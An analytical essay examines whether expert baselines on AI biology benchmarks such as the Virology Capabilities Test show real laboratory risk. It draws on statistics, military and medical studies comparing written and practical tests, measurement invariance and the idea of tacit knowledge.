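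A consensus score, such as the 80% on the tacit-knowledge test, belongs to a group rather than to an individual expert. OpenAI's definition most naturally means that the experts' most common answer matched the answer key on 80% of the questions. As with the three virologists who vote, a group's score is usually higher than its members' individual scores, so a model that scores 75% against an 80% consensus may well be better than every expert who took the test. OpenAI's definition could also mean that the experts' most common answer served as the key, in which case the 80% would measure how far the experts agreed with each other.

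SecureBio's mix of averages and medians seems to make little difference. Zhang and colleagues use expert scores of 32.5% for the MBCT and 31.0% for the HPCT, almost the same as SecureBio's 33% and 31%.

### How much of the experts' score is luck

Because each expert answers few questions, individual scores are very noisy. If a virologist has a 22% chance of getting any question right and answers 10 of them, her score has a standard error of 13 points (the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 10), which is roughly how far it will typically fall from her long-run rate. She has an 8% chance of scoring zero. She also has a 16% chance of getting four or more right, and a score that high would make her look exceptional to an evaluator who saw nothing else.

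Noise matters most for percentiles. If 36 virologists of exactly equal ability each had a 22% chance of answering each question correctly, the expected 80th percentile of their scores would be about 30%, whether they answered 10 questions each or 20, because some would be lucky. OpenAI's bar for the VCT is 31%. Luck alone could therefore account for the whole difference between the average virologist and the "strong" virologist whom the bar represents. The real virologists surely differ in ability, and luck would explain less if each of them answered many more than 20 questions, but OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of questions per expert. To the extent that luck is responsible, the bar overstates what the best fifth of virologists can reliably do, and a model that passes it has done slightly better than it appears.

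The group's average is much more precise. If 36 virologists answered 10 questions each, the average of their 360 answers would have a standard error of about two points, or somewhat more if many people missed the same questions. Chance in who answered which question can't explain o3's 22-point lead or Astra's 34-point lead.

Small groups also make the 80th percentile less reliable. Among the 12 scientists who took TroubleshootingBench, it depends on the scores of the best two or three. If those 12 were a random sample of a larger profession, there would be a 7% chance that all of them scored below the profession's true 80th percentile, in which case even the best score in the group would be too low an estimate. Astra's 12-point lead on that test is therefore less certain than its lead on the VCT.

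Errors in the baseline have an especially large effect on ratios. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models lead biologists by 60% in biology, which means the models answered about 61% of questions correctly and the biologists 38%. If a different group of biologists had averaged 43%, the same models' lead would be 41%, and if the group had averaged 33%, it would be 84%. In percentage points, the lead would range only from 18 to 28. The Institute ran each task ten times per model and calculated standard errors for the models' scores, but it reports none for the biologists' score.

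### What guidance on baselines asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about their biological and chemical tests. Its authors come from organizations including SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the policy institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts in government, companies and universities. It is a reporting standard, so a developer can comply with it and still have run a poor test. It refers readers to a 2025 paper by Wei, Paskov and co-authors for fuller advice on collecting human baselines, and draws on that paper for several of its own points.

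At a minimum, a developer should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and specific fields, an appropriate summary of their scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it should also report how it recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty in their scores and how long they actually spent on a typical question. It should disclose any important differences between the people's test and the model's, such as whether the questions matched. The developer should include all of this in its own report, even if another organization collected the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues warn that experts who lack time, tools or motivation may produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

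The table applies the minimum items to the comparisons in OpenAI's August card (first four rows), the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (fifth row), and Reflection AI's report (last row).

| Baseline | Number of experts | Qualifications | Score | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 | virology experts | average and 78th percentile | missing |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | PhD, over a year of wet-lab work | 80th percentile | missing |
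| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | missing | missing | consensus | missing |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | PhD | 80th percentile | missing |
| Biology and chemistry questions | missing | PhD or equivalent | one figure per question set | missing |
| HPCT and MBCT | missing | expert biologists | a figure above the median | missing |

None of the three documents gives the uncertainty in the experts' scores, how the experts were recruited or what incentives they had. Reflection AI does disclose the matched questions on the HPCT and the MBCT. Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report a time of 15 to 30 minutes for the VCT, and the Institute's report links to a separate account of its methods. But a reader of only one document cannot tell how much time the experts had.

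Earlier reports were no more complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reviewed three reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, which also covers the questions, the marking and the model's test conditions. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and no test in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 5 of 19.

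Evaluators could easily fill most of these gaps, since they must know how many people they recruited and how long they gave them. Doing so would strengthen the second premise considerably but the first very little. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to describe experts by their education or professional experience. Their example of good practice describes 15 invented scientists by their doctorates, years in the field, publications and time in high-containment laboratories. A developer could meet every item on baselines without finding out whether any of its experts can do practical laboratory work, such as keeping a cell line alive.

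## Whether scientists' scores track their own skill at the bench

The third premise of the argument is that people's test scores reflect what makes them able to do laboratory work. Even if a developer confirmed that all its experts could keep a cell line alive, it still wouldn't know whether their scores were related to that ability.

The premise that scientists' scores track their bench skill can mean that experts as a group outscore novices, that experts who score higher are also better at the bench, or that a high score is enough for bench success. The published baselines give direct evidence only about the first claim, because none of the reports discussed so far gives both a written score and laboratory results for the same expert. The nearest evidence on the other two comes from soldiers and medical students who took both written and practical tests.

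### The gap between experts and novices

On the VCT, the experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored about four times as high as novices who had only the internet (22.2% against 5.1%), and on the HPCT about three times as high (31% against 10.4%). The ten novices who took the written tests came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, so a virologist differs from them in many ways. She has taken years of courses, read hundreds of papers, learned which search terms to use, heard colleagues complain about failed experiments and worked at the bench herself. Any of these could raise her score.

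*Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who design medical tests, calls comparisons between experts and novices weak evidence that a test measures the intended skill, because experts may be better at other skills too. Even so, 73% of studies of simulation-based assessment report such a comparison. The guide gives the example of a test that is meant to measure suturing but measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would beat medical students on it because they are better at both, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing. In the same way, virologists would outscore philosophers on a test that measured only familiarity with virology papers.

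Experts could also far outscore novices even if scores and bench skill were unrelated among the experts. Suppose 36 virologists have identical knowledge, but their experiments succeed at very different rates because some are more careful than others. Add 36 novices who score 5% and can't do the experiments. Written scores and bench success would be clearly correlated across all 72 people, but among the virologists, scores would not predict who is good at the bench.

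The novices' results are also evidence that a high score isn't enough to show skill at the bench. With a language model's help, they outscored the experts on the VCT, but consulting a model doesn't teach anyone to handle cells.

### Why working virologists miss most of the questions

Virologists miss nearly four in five VCT questions from their own sub-fields, yet they run experiments for a living. Their low score is hard to explain if the VCT measures laboratory ability. A high score can't be necessary for success at the bench, because virology laboratories would otherwise produce very little.

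One reply is that the questions sample rare problems. Suppose that 95 of every 100 problems a virologist meets are familiar, and that she solves 90% of those but only 22% of the five unfamiliar ones. She solves about 87 of the 100, and doubling her success on the unfamiliar problems to 44% would raise that to about 88. Her score on a test made up entirely of unfamiliar problems would double, although she would solve barely more of the problems she meets at work. These numbers are invented, and they understate the value of rare knowledge, because a single unsolved problem can hold up a project for months.

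The other reply is that experts solve their own problems with time, colleagues and repeated attempts, while the VCT allows one answer and gives no feedback. If each attempt at a diagnosis had an independent 22% chance of being right, a virologist would have a 71% chance of finding the answer within five attempts and a 92% chance within ten. With a 55.8% chance per attempt, which is GPT-6 Astra's score, the chance within five would be 98%. In this simple model, a higher score mostly saves time, cutting the average number of attempts from 4.5 to 1.8. Real attempts are not independent. A failed remedy rules out one cause, but a virologist with a mistaken idea of the problem may keep making the same error.

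I find both replies convincing as a defense of virologists, but they weaken the third premise.

The more that success at the bench depends on familiar problems, persistence and helpful colleagues, the less a single answer to a rare problem can show about who is good at it. Rare knowledge could still be a sign of general experience, since a virologist who has seen odd failures has probably run many experiments. That is plausible, but only data comparing virologists' scores with their bench skill could confirm it.

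The test might also be too hard. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that an overly difficult test fails to detect expertise because everyone, including the experts, scores poorly. The VCT can distinguish virologists from philosophers, but it may be too hard to distinguish more skilled virologists from less skilled ones, especially if each answers only a few questions.

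Ho and Berg take a poor score on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a good score as highly ambiguous. The low expert score also complicates this argument, because virologists with poor scores do run successful experiments, so a poor score doesn't rule out ability in a person. But virologists can do the work themselves, consult colleagues and try again over weeks, while a model that gives advice contributes only its answers. Ho and Berg's reading of low scores can therefore be right for models even though it would be wrong for virologists.

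### Soldiers who took both kinds of test

The US military has tested the same people on paper and in practice, on a larger scale than anyone is likely to attempt with virologists. In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that a scoring error had let in about 250,000 recruits who would normally have missed the entrance standard. Officials could not say how much this had harmed job performance, because they had mostly assumed that entrance scores predicted it. The resulting Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement project collected data from more than 15,000 troops. For each job, troops carried out about 15 tasks in front of an examiner, and in many jobs they also took a written test of job knowledge.

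The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the correlations between the two tests in 15 specialties. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The correlations range from 0.35 for vehicle and generator mechanics to 0.61 for Marine machine gunners, and most are between 0.4 and 0.6. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that when two soldiers take both tests, the one with the higher written score also does better on the practical test 61% of the time. At 0.61, this happens 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

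The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because measurement error in either test weakens the correlation. For Navy machinist's mates, the observed correlation is 0.43, and the Council estimates that it would be 0.55 if both tests were perfectly reliable. The psychologist John Hunter, who assumed that knowing how to do something is much the same as being able to do it, made larger corrections and got figures as high as 0.80. The Council notes that those corrections rest on strong assumptions, and that a person may be able to describe a task without being able to perform it.

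Two comparisons within the Army data favor written tests like the VCT. Researchers gave soldiers in nine jobs a test limited to what their training classes had covered and a job-knowledge test that also included things soldiers learn on the job. The classroom test had an average correlation of about 0.35 with practical performance, and the job-knowledge test about 0.45, which supports Ho and Berg's preference for questions drawn from laboratory practice over textbook-style ones. Ratings of soldiers' job performance correlated less strongly than either test, at 0.18 to 0.28. An evaluator who checked the VCT by asking laboratory heads which of their virologists are good at the bench might therefore be using a poorer measure than the VCT itself.

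Written tests also predict practical skill better for some tasks than for others. Among Marine riflemen, scores on a general aptitude test correlated at 0.51 with land navigation but at only 0.13 with live rifle fire. That test did not measure job knowledge, but the same contrast probably exists in a laboratory, since working out why an assay failed is more like navigation and keeping cells free of contamination for weeks is more like shooting. If so, a virologist's VCT score is a better guide to her troubleshooting than to her handling of cells.

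The gap between two groups on a written test is also a poor guide to the gap in their practical skill. Black service members averaged 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) below nonminority members on the written job-knowledge test, but only 0.36 below them on the hands-on test. The National Research Council warns that these data are limited. Still, if the gap between two groups in the same jobs can be twice as large on a written test as on a hands-on one, the fourfold gap between virologists and novices on the VCT is weak evidence of how much their bench skills differ.

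### What a correlation of 0.40 looks like

The National Research Council uses an invented group of 400 workers to illustrate how test scores and performance can be related. The correlation is 0.40, which the Council describes as typical of such studies. The table gives the share of workers with low, middle and high scores who reach each level of performance.

| Performance on the job | Low score | Middle score | High score |
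|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate or better | 53% | 92% | 98% |
| Above average or better | 13% | 20% | 45% |
| Superior | 2% | 8% | 15% |

In this example, more than half of the low scorers do adequate work, so adequate work does not require a high score. Nearly all the high scorers do adequate work but only 15% do superior work, so whether a high score is enough depends on the standard. A correlation between virologists' scores and their bench skill would therefore not show whether a given score is enough to grow a virus or assemble a DNA construct, because that depends on how demanding the procedure is.

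The designers of the military project chose tasks that would spread soldiers' scores out, and left out those that everyone would pass or fail. The results therefore show how soldiers compare with one another, but not whether any of them is good enough for the job. The Council thought that tests built around levels of mastery would have served policy better. Comparing a model with virologists has the same limitation, since it ranks the model against them without showing what either can do.

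### Job performance in civilian work

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines results from many studies of hiring tests. It estimates the average correlation between written job-knowledge tests and overall job performance at 0.40, down from an earlier estimate of 0.48. The correlation would fall below 0.23 in about one setting in ten. Work-sample tests, in which applicants carry out part of the job, had a slightly lower average correlation of 0.33.

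Overall job performance covers much more than manual skill, so this result doesn't show that a written test is as good as a practical one. A virologist's job performance would include choosing experiments, writing papers and supervising students, all of which draw on knowledge that a written test can measure. The military's hands-on tests are the better comparison for whether someone can get a procedure to work.

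The expert scores quoted so far are not broken down by years at the bench. Evaluators might check their baselines by adding that breakdown. If virologists with 15 years of practice scored far above those with two, that would give some support to the premise that scores track bench skill. But seniority is a poor stand-in for skill, since years of experience had a correlation of only 0.07 with job performance. Hands-on scores did rise with time in service among 7,093 soldiers in 23 jobs, but these soldiers were in their first enlistment, when people learn fastest, and the early gains may well level off later.

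*Comparing study features is easy but identifying next steps is hard*, a study of biology teaching, gives another reason for caution about experience. It describes a written test of critical thinking about ecology experiments. Introductory students averaged 65%, students in advanced courses did almost no better at 66%, and experts averaged 78%. The experts did better on questions about what to do next, but no better than students at comparing two research groups' studies. An average over a whole test can therefore hide which skills experts are better at.

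### Written examinations and technical skill in medicine

Medicine is closer to laboratory work than soldiering is, because doctors and bench scientists both need detailed knowledge and manual skill. Medical schools often test practical skill with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students perform tasks at a series of stations while an examiner scores them.

*An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance* (2003) compared a large clinical skills examination with the multiple-choice part of the US licensing examination for 6,372 graduates of foreign medical schools and 858 American students. *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training* compared 79 students' practical scores with their scores on a 15-point knowledge test. *Development and Evaluation of a Proficiency-based and Simulation-based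 Surgical Skills Training* covered skills such as suturing, incision and local anaesthesia. In *Anatomy meets dentistry!*, dental students answered anatomy questions and had to find structures by touch. The table's last column again assumes that both scores follow bell curves.

| Practical skill | Correlation with written score | Chance that the higher written scorer is also better in practice |
|---|---|---|
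| Clinical skills examination | 0.16 to 0.38 | 55% to 62% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 0.38 | 62% |
| Suturing and other surgical skills | about 0.17 | 55% |
| Finding structures by touch (dentistry) | 0.66 | 73% |

The surgical study reports a significance test, not a correlation, so the 0.17 is the correlation implied by that test for 115 students. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The knowledge test also had poor to moderate internal consistency, meaning that its questions didn't all measure the same thing, so the study could have missed a real but modest relationship. The ultrasound figure is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.55.

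The dental result is the exception, plausibly because the skill depends directly on the knowledge. A student who doesn't know where a muscle lies can't find it by touch. The students had also received different kinds of training, in groups of only 12 to 14, and good training may have raised both scores.

Evidence from surgery gives less support for written tests. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, found that scores on the first part of the licensing examination were inconsistently related to surgical trainees' success across 20 articles, many of which measured success partly by further written examinations. *Virtual Reality Training Versus Blended Learning of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a trial with novices in keyhole surgery, reports a correlation of 0.24 between one multiple-choice question and one rated step of the operation. A single correlation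 of that size could easily be due to chance if the researchers compared many questions with many steps.

Practical skill is hard to measure, which lowers all of these correlations. In the ultrasound study, students' scores at different stations had a correlation of only about 0.14, so doing well on one practical task did little to predict performance on another. In the military project, soldiers' results also depended heavily on which tasks they happened to get, even though examiners agreed closely. Similarly, a virologist who keeps one cell line healthy may struggle with another procedure, so a fair test of her bench skill would have to include several.

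### Range restriction

Test scores might correlate less strongly with job performance among virologists than among soldiers, even if knowledge matters just as much to virologists' work. Correlations weaken when everyone measured is already highly selected, an effect called range restriction. Universities and laboratories select whom they admit and hire, and people whose experiments keep failing tend to leave. Those who remain may differ little in knowledge, so patience, equipment and luck explain more of the differences in their results.

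Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would be in a wider population:

R = ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among the experts, *u* is the wider population's standard deviation on the test divided by the experts', and *R* is the estimated correlation in the wider population. If *r* is 0.20 and *u* is 2, then *R* is 0.40 divided by the square root of 1.12, or about 0.38. A correlation that looks weak among virologists would then be nearly twice as strong among, say, everyone with a biology degree.

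The factor of two is only an illustration. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers have routinely overcorrected for range restriction. When employers choose people on some basis other than the test, as they did with virologists and the VCT, the spread of test scores usually shrinks by less than 10%. If it shrank by 10%, a correlation of 0.20 among those hired would correspond to only 0.22 among the applicants.

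If the wider population is the general public, the correction could go the other way. Most people would score near the bottom of the VCT, as the novices did, so their scores may be less spread out than the virologists'. The formula also assumes that bench skill rises linearly with the score, which is unlikely where nearly everyone is guessing.

When a model outscores virologists, a reader wants to know what a higher score means among people who already score like virologists. The relevant figure for that is the uncorrected correlation of 0.20 rather than the corrected one. Because of range restriction, a weak correlation among experts doesn't show that knowledge is useless at the bench, but correcting for it doesn't make the score any better at picking out the best virologist.

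Based on the military and medical results, a reasonable guess is that the correlation between virologists' test scores and their bench skill is between 0.2 and 0.4. The higher scorer of two virologists would then be the better experimenter 56% to 63% of the time.

### What a direct test would take

A study of virologists could replace this guess, but it would need more people and more questions than the existing baselines have. If virologists' true abilities on the VCT had a standard deviation of 10 points and each virologist answered 10 questions, only about 38% of the variation in their scores would reflect real differences, and the rest would be luck. If the bench test were also as reliable as the Navy's hands-on test for machinist's mates, and the true correlation between VCT ability and bench ability were 0.5, the measured correlation would average only 0.26.

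With 36 virologists, the number in the VCT's baseline, the 95% confidence interval around that figure would run from about −0.07 to 0.54, which is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. Researchers would need about 110 virologists for an 80% chance of detecting the link, or about 55 if each answered 50 questions. If the study used laboratory records instead of new experiments, virologists who take on harder procedures would look less skilled than they are.

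### The missing group

The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues lacked both knowledge of the literature and practice at the bench, while the virologists presumably had both. A smaller study could show how much of the virologists' lead comes from bench work by testing people who have only one of the two.

| | Has worked at the bench | Has never worked at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the literature well | Virologists: 22.2% on the VCT | Not in the study |
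| Doesn't know the literature | Not in the study | Novices with the internet: 5.1% |

The VCT could be given to people who know the literature well but have never worked at a bench, such as some journal editors, patent examiners, biosecurity analysts and computational biologists. If they scored about 22%, reading alone would account for the virologists' lead, and the VCT would provide little evidence about bench practice. If they scored about 5%, the test would depend on something people learn by doing experiments, which would strongly support the third premise. A score in between seems most likely and would show roughly how much each kind of learning contributes. Testing experienced technicians who rarely read papers would provide the opposite check.

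This study could be small. If a dozen such readers answered 10 questions each, their average would have a standard error of about four points, compared with a gap of 17 points between virologists and novices. These readers are also the people who most resemble a language model, which is trained on a great deal of virology text but has no bench experience. The UK AI Security Institute's baseline is open to people from biosecurity policy, so the institute may already have some of the data and could publish those people's scores separately.

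## Whether a score means the same for a model as for a scientist

The main reason to doubt the fourth premise, that a score means the same for a model as for a scientist, is that models are trained on text about laboratory work but have never done any.

A virologist learns why experiments fail through years of lab work, which also trains her hands and eyes. Her answers on a test are therefore a sign of skills the test doesn't measure. A laboratory head who hires her because she explained well why a culture was dying will probably also get someone who can keep a culture sterile.

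A virologist's correct answers are a sign of manual skill because laboratory practice is a common cause of both. Callused fingertips are a similar sign that someone plays the guitar well, but rubbing your fingertips with sandpaper won't improve your playing. A language model handles nothing while it learns, so its correct answers are not a sign of manual skill.

A model's correct diagnosis is as correct as a scientist's. But a reader can't assume that the model has the other abilities they would expect of a scientist, such as noticing that a flask smells wrong or knowing which incubator runs hot. A model might have some of these abilities with the right equipment and information, but each needs its own evidence.

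### A sociologist who passed for a physicist

People, too, can give good answers about a field without having the practical ability to work in it. Harry Collins, a sociologist, has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 without doing their research. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes a test in which he and a gravitational physicist answered seven questions set by an expert. Nine researchers in the field then tried to identify the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

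Collins later sat a more elaborate version of the test, with eight technical questions. He reports in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* that his marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists. He calls this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without being able to do its work. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a person can learn a community's language without sharing the physical way of life it grew from.

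This case involves one man and a handful of questions, which were about physics rather than failed equipment. Still, his answers were good, and anyone who had inferred from them that he could do the physicists' research would have been wrong. People rarely make that mistake about each other, because hardly anyone spends decades listening to specialists in a field without joining it.

### Measurement invariance and how to test it

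Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, call the condition behind the fourth premise measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here *X* is a test-taker's answers, ξ is the underlying ability, *g* is the test-taker's group and *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. The condition is that test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of each result, whichever group they belong to. If it fails for virologists and models, a virologist and a model that both score 40% could have different amounts of virology knowledge.

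One way to check is to fit a simple equation to each question in each group:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The term αᵢ reflects how easy question *i* is, the factor loading λᵢ reflects how strongly the answer depends on ability, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose skilled virologists usually get a question about contaminated cultures right and weaker ones usually miss it, while every model gets it right because the answer is in a popular manual. The loading would be large for virologists and near zero for models, so the question would not measure the same thing in both groups.

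Researchers have applied such checks to language models mostly with questionnaires about personality and attitudes. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings differed substantially between models and people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews this work and describes three models that tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some ran in the opposite direction.

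These results are only weak evidence about the VCT, because such questionnaires have no right answers. Agreeing with every statement would also lower a model's VCT score, since a model gets no credit for a question if it ticks even one false statement.

For tests with right answers, psychometricians look for differential item functioning by comparing two groups' success on one question among test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the test. For example, second-language speakers may do worse on a mathematics question with difficult wording than classmates who are equally good at mathematics.

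Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to people and chatbots, and believe they were the first to do so. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 respondents. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, answered both tests 20 times each. For each question, the researchers fitted this model:

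logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

*R* is the score on all the other questions, and *G* is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If β₂ differs from zero, the question favors chatbots or people even when their ability is equal. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of that advantage changes with ability.

The students averaged 71% on the 22 chemistry questions and the chatbots 76%, but the groups were far apart on single questions. On one, 43% of the students and 92% of the chatbots were right, and on another, 66% of the students and 24% of the chatbots were. The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance-exam questions. To check for false alarms, the researchers put randomly chosen people in the chatbots' place 50 times. No entrance-exam question was a false alarm in any run. In chemistry, the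 only frequent false alarms were three questions that barely distinguished strong students from weak ones, and one of these was among the ten chemistry questions flagged for the chatbots.

Two chemistry education experts reviewed most of the flagged chemistry questions for a pattern. The chatbots did better than equally able students on rule-bound problems, such as tracking a concentration through several changes to a solution. They did worse on incomplete diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The UK AI Security Institute's results fit this pattern, since models overtook its experts on text-only troubleshooting about a year before they did on troubleshooting with images.

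The study tested school students rather than virologists. It also pooled old and new chatbots, which produced two separate clusters of ability and made the matching less reliable. The newer models may also have seen some of the questions in training. The study's evidence that equal total scores can hide different abilities is stronger than its evidence about where today's models are weak.

The VCT's current human baseline is too small for this analysis. If each of the 36 virologists answered 10 questions, each of the 322 questions would get an average of 1.1 human answers. Having 100 virologists all answer the same 20 questions would be a reasonable start, and would take up to 1,000 hours of their time in total.

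Whether models and people find the same questions hard is some indirect evidence of whether a score means the same for both. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate how difficult questions would be for students. GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulties, and those of the older GPT-4.1 had 0.44. The models agreed more with each other than with the students' results. But a model can misjudge what students find hard and still find the same questions hard itself. When models answer the questions themselves, they can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), though how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

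Sühr and colleagues warn that how a model compares with a group of people on one task may not hold on another. For example, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored far above the experts on the VCT but below the bar on ProtocolQA.

Differential item functioning also can't detect an advantage that improves all of a model's answers equally, such as having seen the whole test, because it matches test-takers on their other answers. Even if the VCT passed every check, equal scores would mean only equal virology knowledge, because invariance concerns the ability that a test measures, not the other abilities that usually accompany it in people.

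### Borrowed knowledge and unpracticed hands

A numerical example shows how much those other abilities can matter. Let *K* be a scientist's knowledge and *H* her handling skill, both in standard deviations from the average scientist, so +2 is far above average. Suppose *K* and *H* correlate at 0.7 among scientists and bench success equals 0.5*K* + 0.5*H*.

A scientist with *K* = +2 has an expected *H* of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so her expected success is 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7. A novice with *H* = −3 who gets *K* = +2 from a model has a success of 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Someone who treated the model's score as a scientist's would predict 1.7, which is 2.2 too high, entirely because the novice's *H* is −3 rather than 1.4.

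Averaging *K* and *H* lets knowledge make up for clumsiness. For some work, it is more realistic to set success equal to the lower of the two. The table gives both versions and adds an experienced technician who is skilled with their hands but knows little theory.

| Person | *K* and *H* averaged | Weaker of *K* and *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist, *K* = +2, *H* = +1.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| Novice alone, *K* = −3, *H* = −3 | −3 | −3 |
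| Novice with the model's *K* = +2 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Technician alone, *K* = −1, *H* = +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Technician with the model's *K* = +2 | +1.5 | +1 |

If the two are averaged, the model raises the novice from the bottom to above about 29% of the scientists (assuming bell curves). If the weaker one sets the limit, the novice gains nothing. The technician gains a lot in both cases.

Averaging suits tasks in which good decisions can make up for poor handling. DNA cloning is fairly close to this, because sloppy work usually yields fewer correct constructs rather than none, and someone who knows how to check the candidates needs only one correct construct. Keeping human cells alive for weeks is closer to the weaker-skill version, since a single contamination can end the attempt however well the person understands the biology. Working out from photographs and records why an assay failed hardly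 involves *H*, and a VCT score is most directly informative about this task.

The example favors the model by assuming the novice can use all of its knowledge, although a beginner may not know what to ask. But it also fixes *H* at −3, which counts against the model because people improve with practice. A novice who reached *H* = −1 with a model's coaching would score +0.5 by averaging and −1 by the weaker-skill rule.

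The correlation of 0.7 is also an assumption. If it were 0.3, the scientist's expected *H* would be 0.6 and her expected success 1.3. The weaker the correlation among scientists, the less a good score shows about anyone's hands-on skill, including a scientist's.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

*H* is part of what people mean by tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the term famous with the idea that we know more than we can tell. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into three kinds and says that his earlier writings conflated them. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but goes unspoken because, for example, someone is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realize that a newcomer needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to describe how. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community,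 like the rules of a language. Chicago Reference illustrates the last two with cycling, in which balancing is somatic and getting through traffic is partly collective.

The table applies the three kinds to a laboratory. The examples are illustrations, and most real tasks involve all three.

| Kind | Laboratory example | What a written or image question can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | One supplier's batch of a reagent often fails, and nobody has published this | All of it, once somebody writes it down |
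| Somatic | How hard to press the plunger of a pipette, the tool for moving small volumes of liquid | Facts about the skill, and some trained perception through photographs |
| Collective | Whether a result is clean enough for the field to believe | Part of it, where the question writers share a clear standard |

Relational knowledge is a larger part of laboratory know-how than it seems. In 1974, Collins published a paper on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and he now thinks that much of the builders' tacit knowledge was relational. He writes that until someone spells out relational knowledge, it feels the same as other tacit knowledge, and people get it only by spending time with those who have it.

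Experts can therefore be wrong about which kind of tacit knowledge they have. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test includes questions that supposedly only people who have tried the protocol can answer. Astra got at least 63% of that test right without having tried any of the protocols. Presumably the questions it answered tested relational knowledge, or it could work out the answers from general knowledge. In either case the knowledge could be put into words, which is a reason not to treat success on such questions as a sign of somatic skill.

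Collins thinks nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. He allows that machines could do much of a master baker's work, but not judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a "fringe science" paper, largely on the basis of tacit knowledge from conversations, mostly spoken, within closed groups of experts. A model trained on published text could have read the paper, but it would have missed those conversations unless somebody wrote them down.

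Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" differently. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, which concerns structures inside a system that cause and explain what it does. A model's having tacit knowledge in that sense would not be evidence that anyone can pipette.

### How much the hands-on kind matters

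The people most skeptical of AI-driven biological risk base much of their argument on somatic knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by apprenticeship. She reports that students sometimes try pipetting more than 50 times before it works, and that experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure as a guitarist adjusts finger pressure on a string. She also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and microbiologists among its members. Its attempt to spread anthrax harmed no one, which Olvera attributes to a lack of experience with the particular steps.

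A reader who reports having worked with DNA disputes this in a comment below the essay. The reader argues that most solutions require only basic hand-eye coordination and knowing how to use a pipette, and that first-year chemistry courses already teach the measurement problems Olvera describes. The reader attributes the cult's failure to "freakish incompetence". If the reader is right, *H* is more like a low threshold than half of the total, and a novice could cross it with some weeks of practice. Both accounts are informal, and Olvera and the reader may have different tasks in mind, since Olvera's most vivid examples involve unusually fragile molecules.

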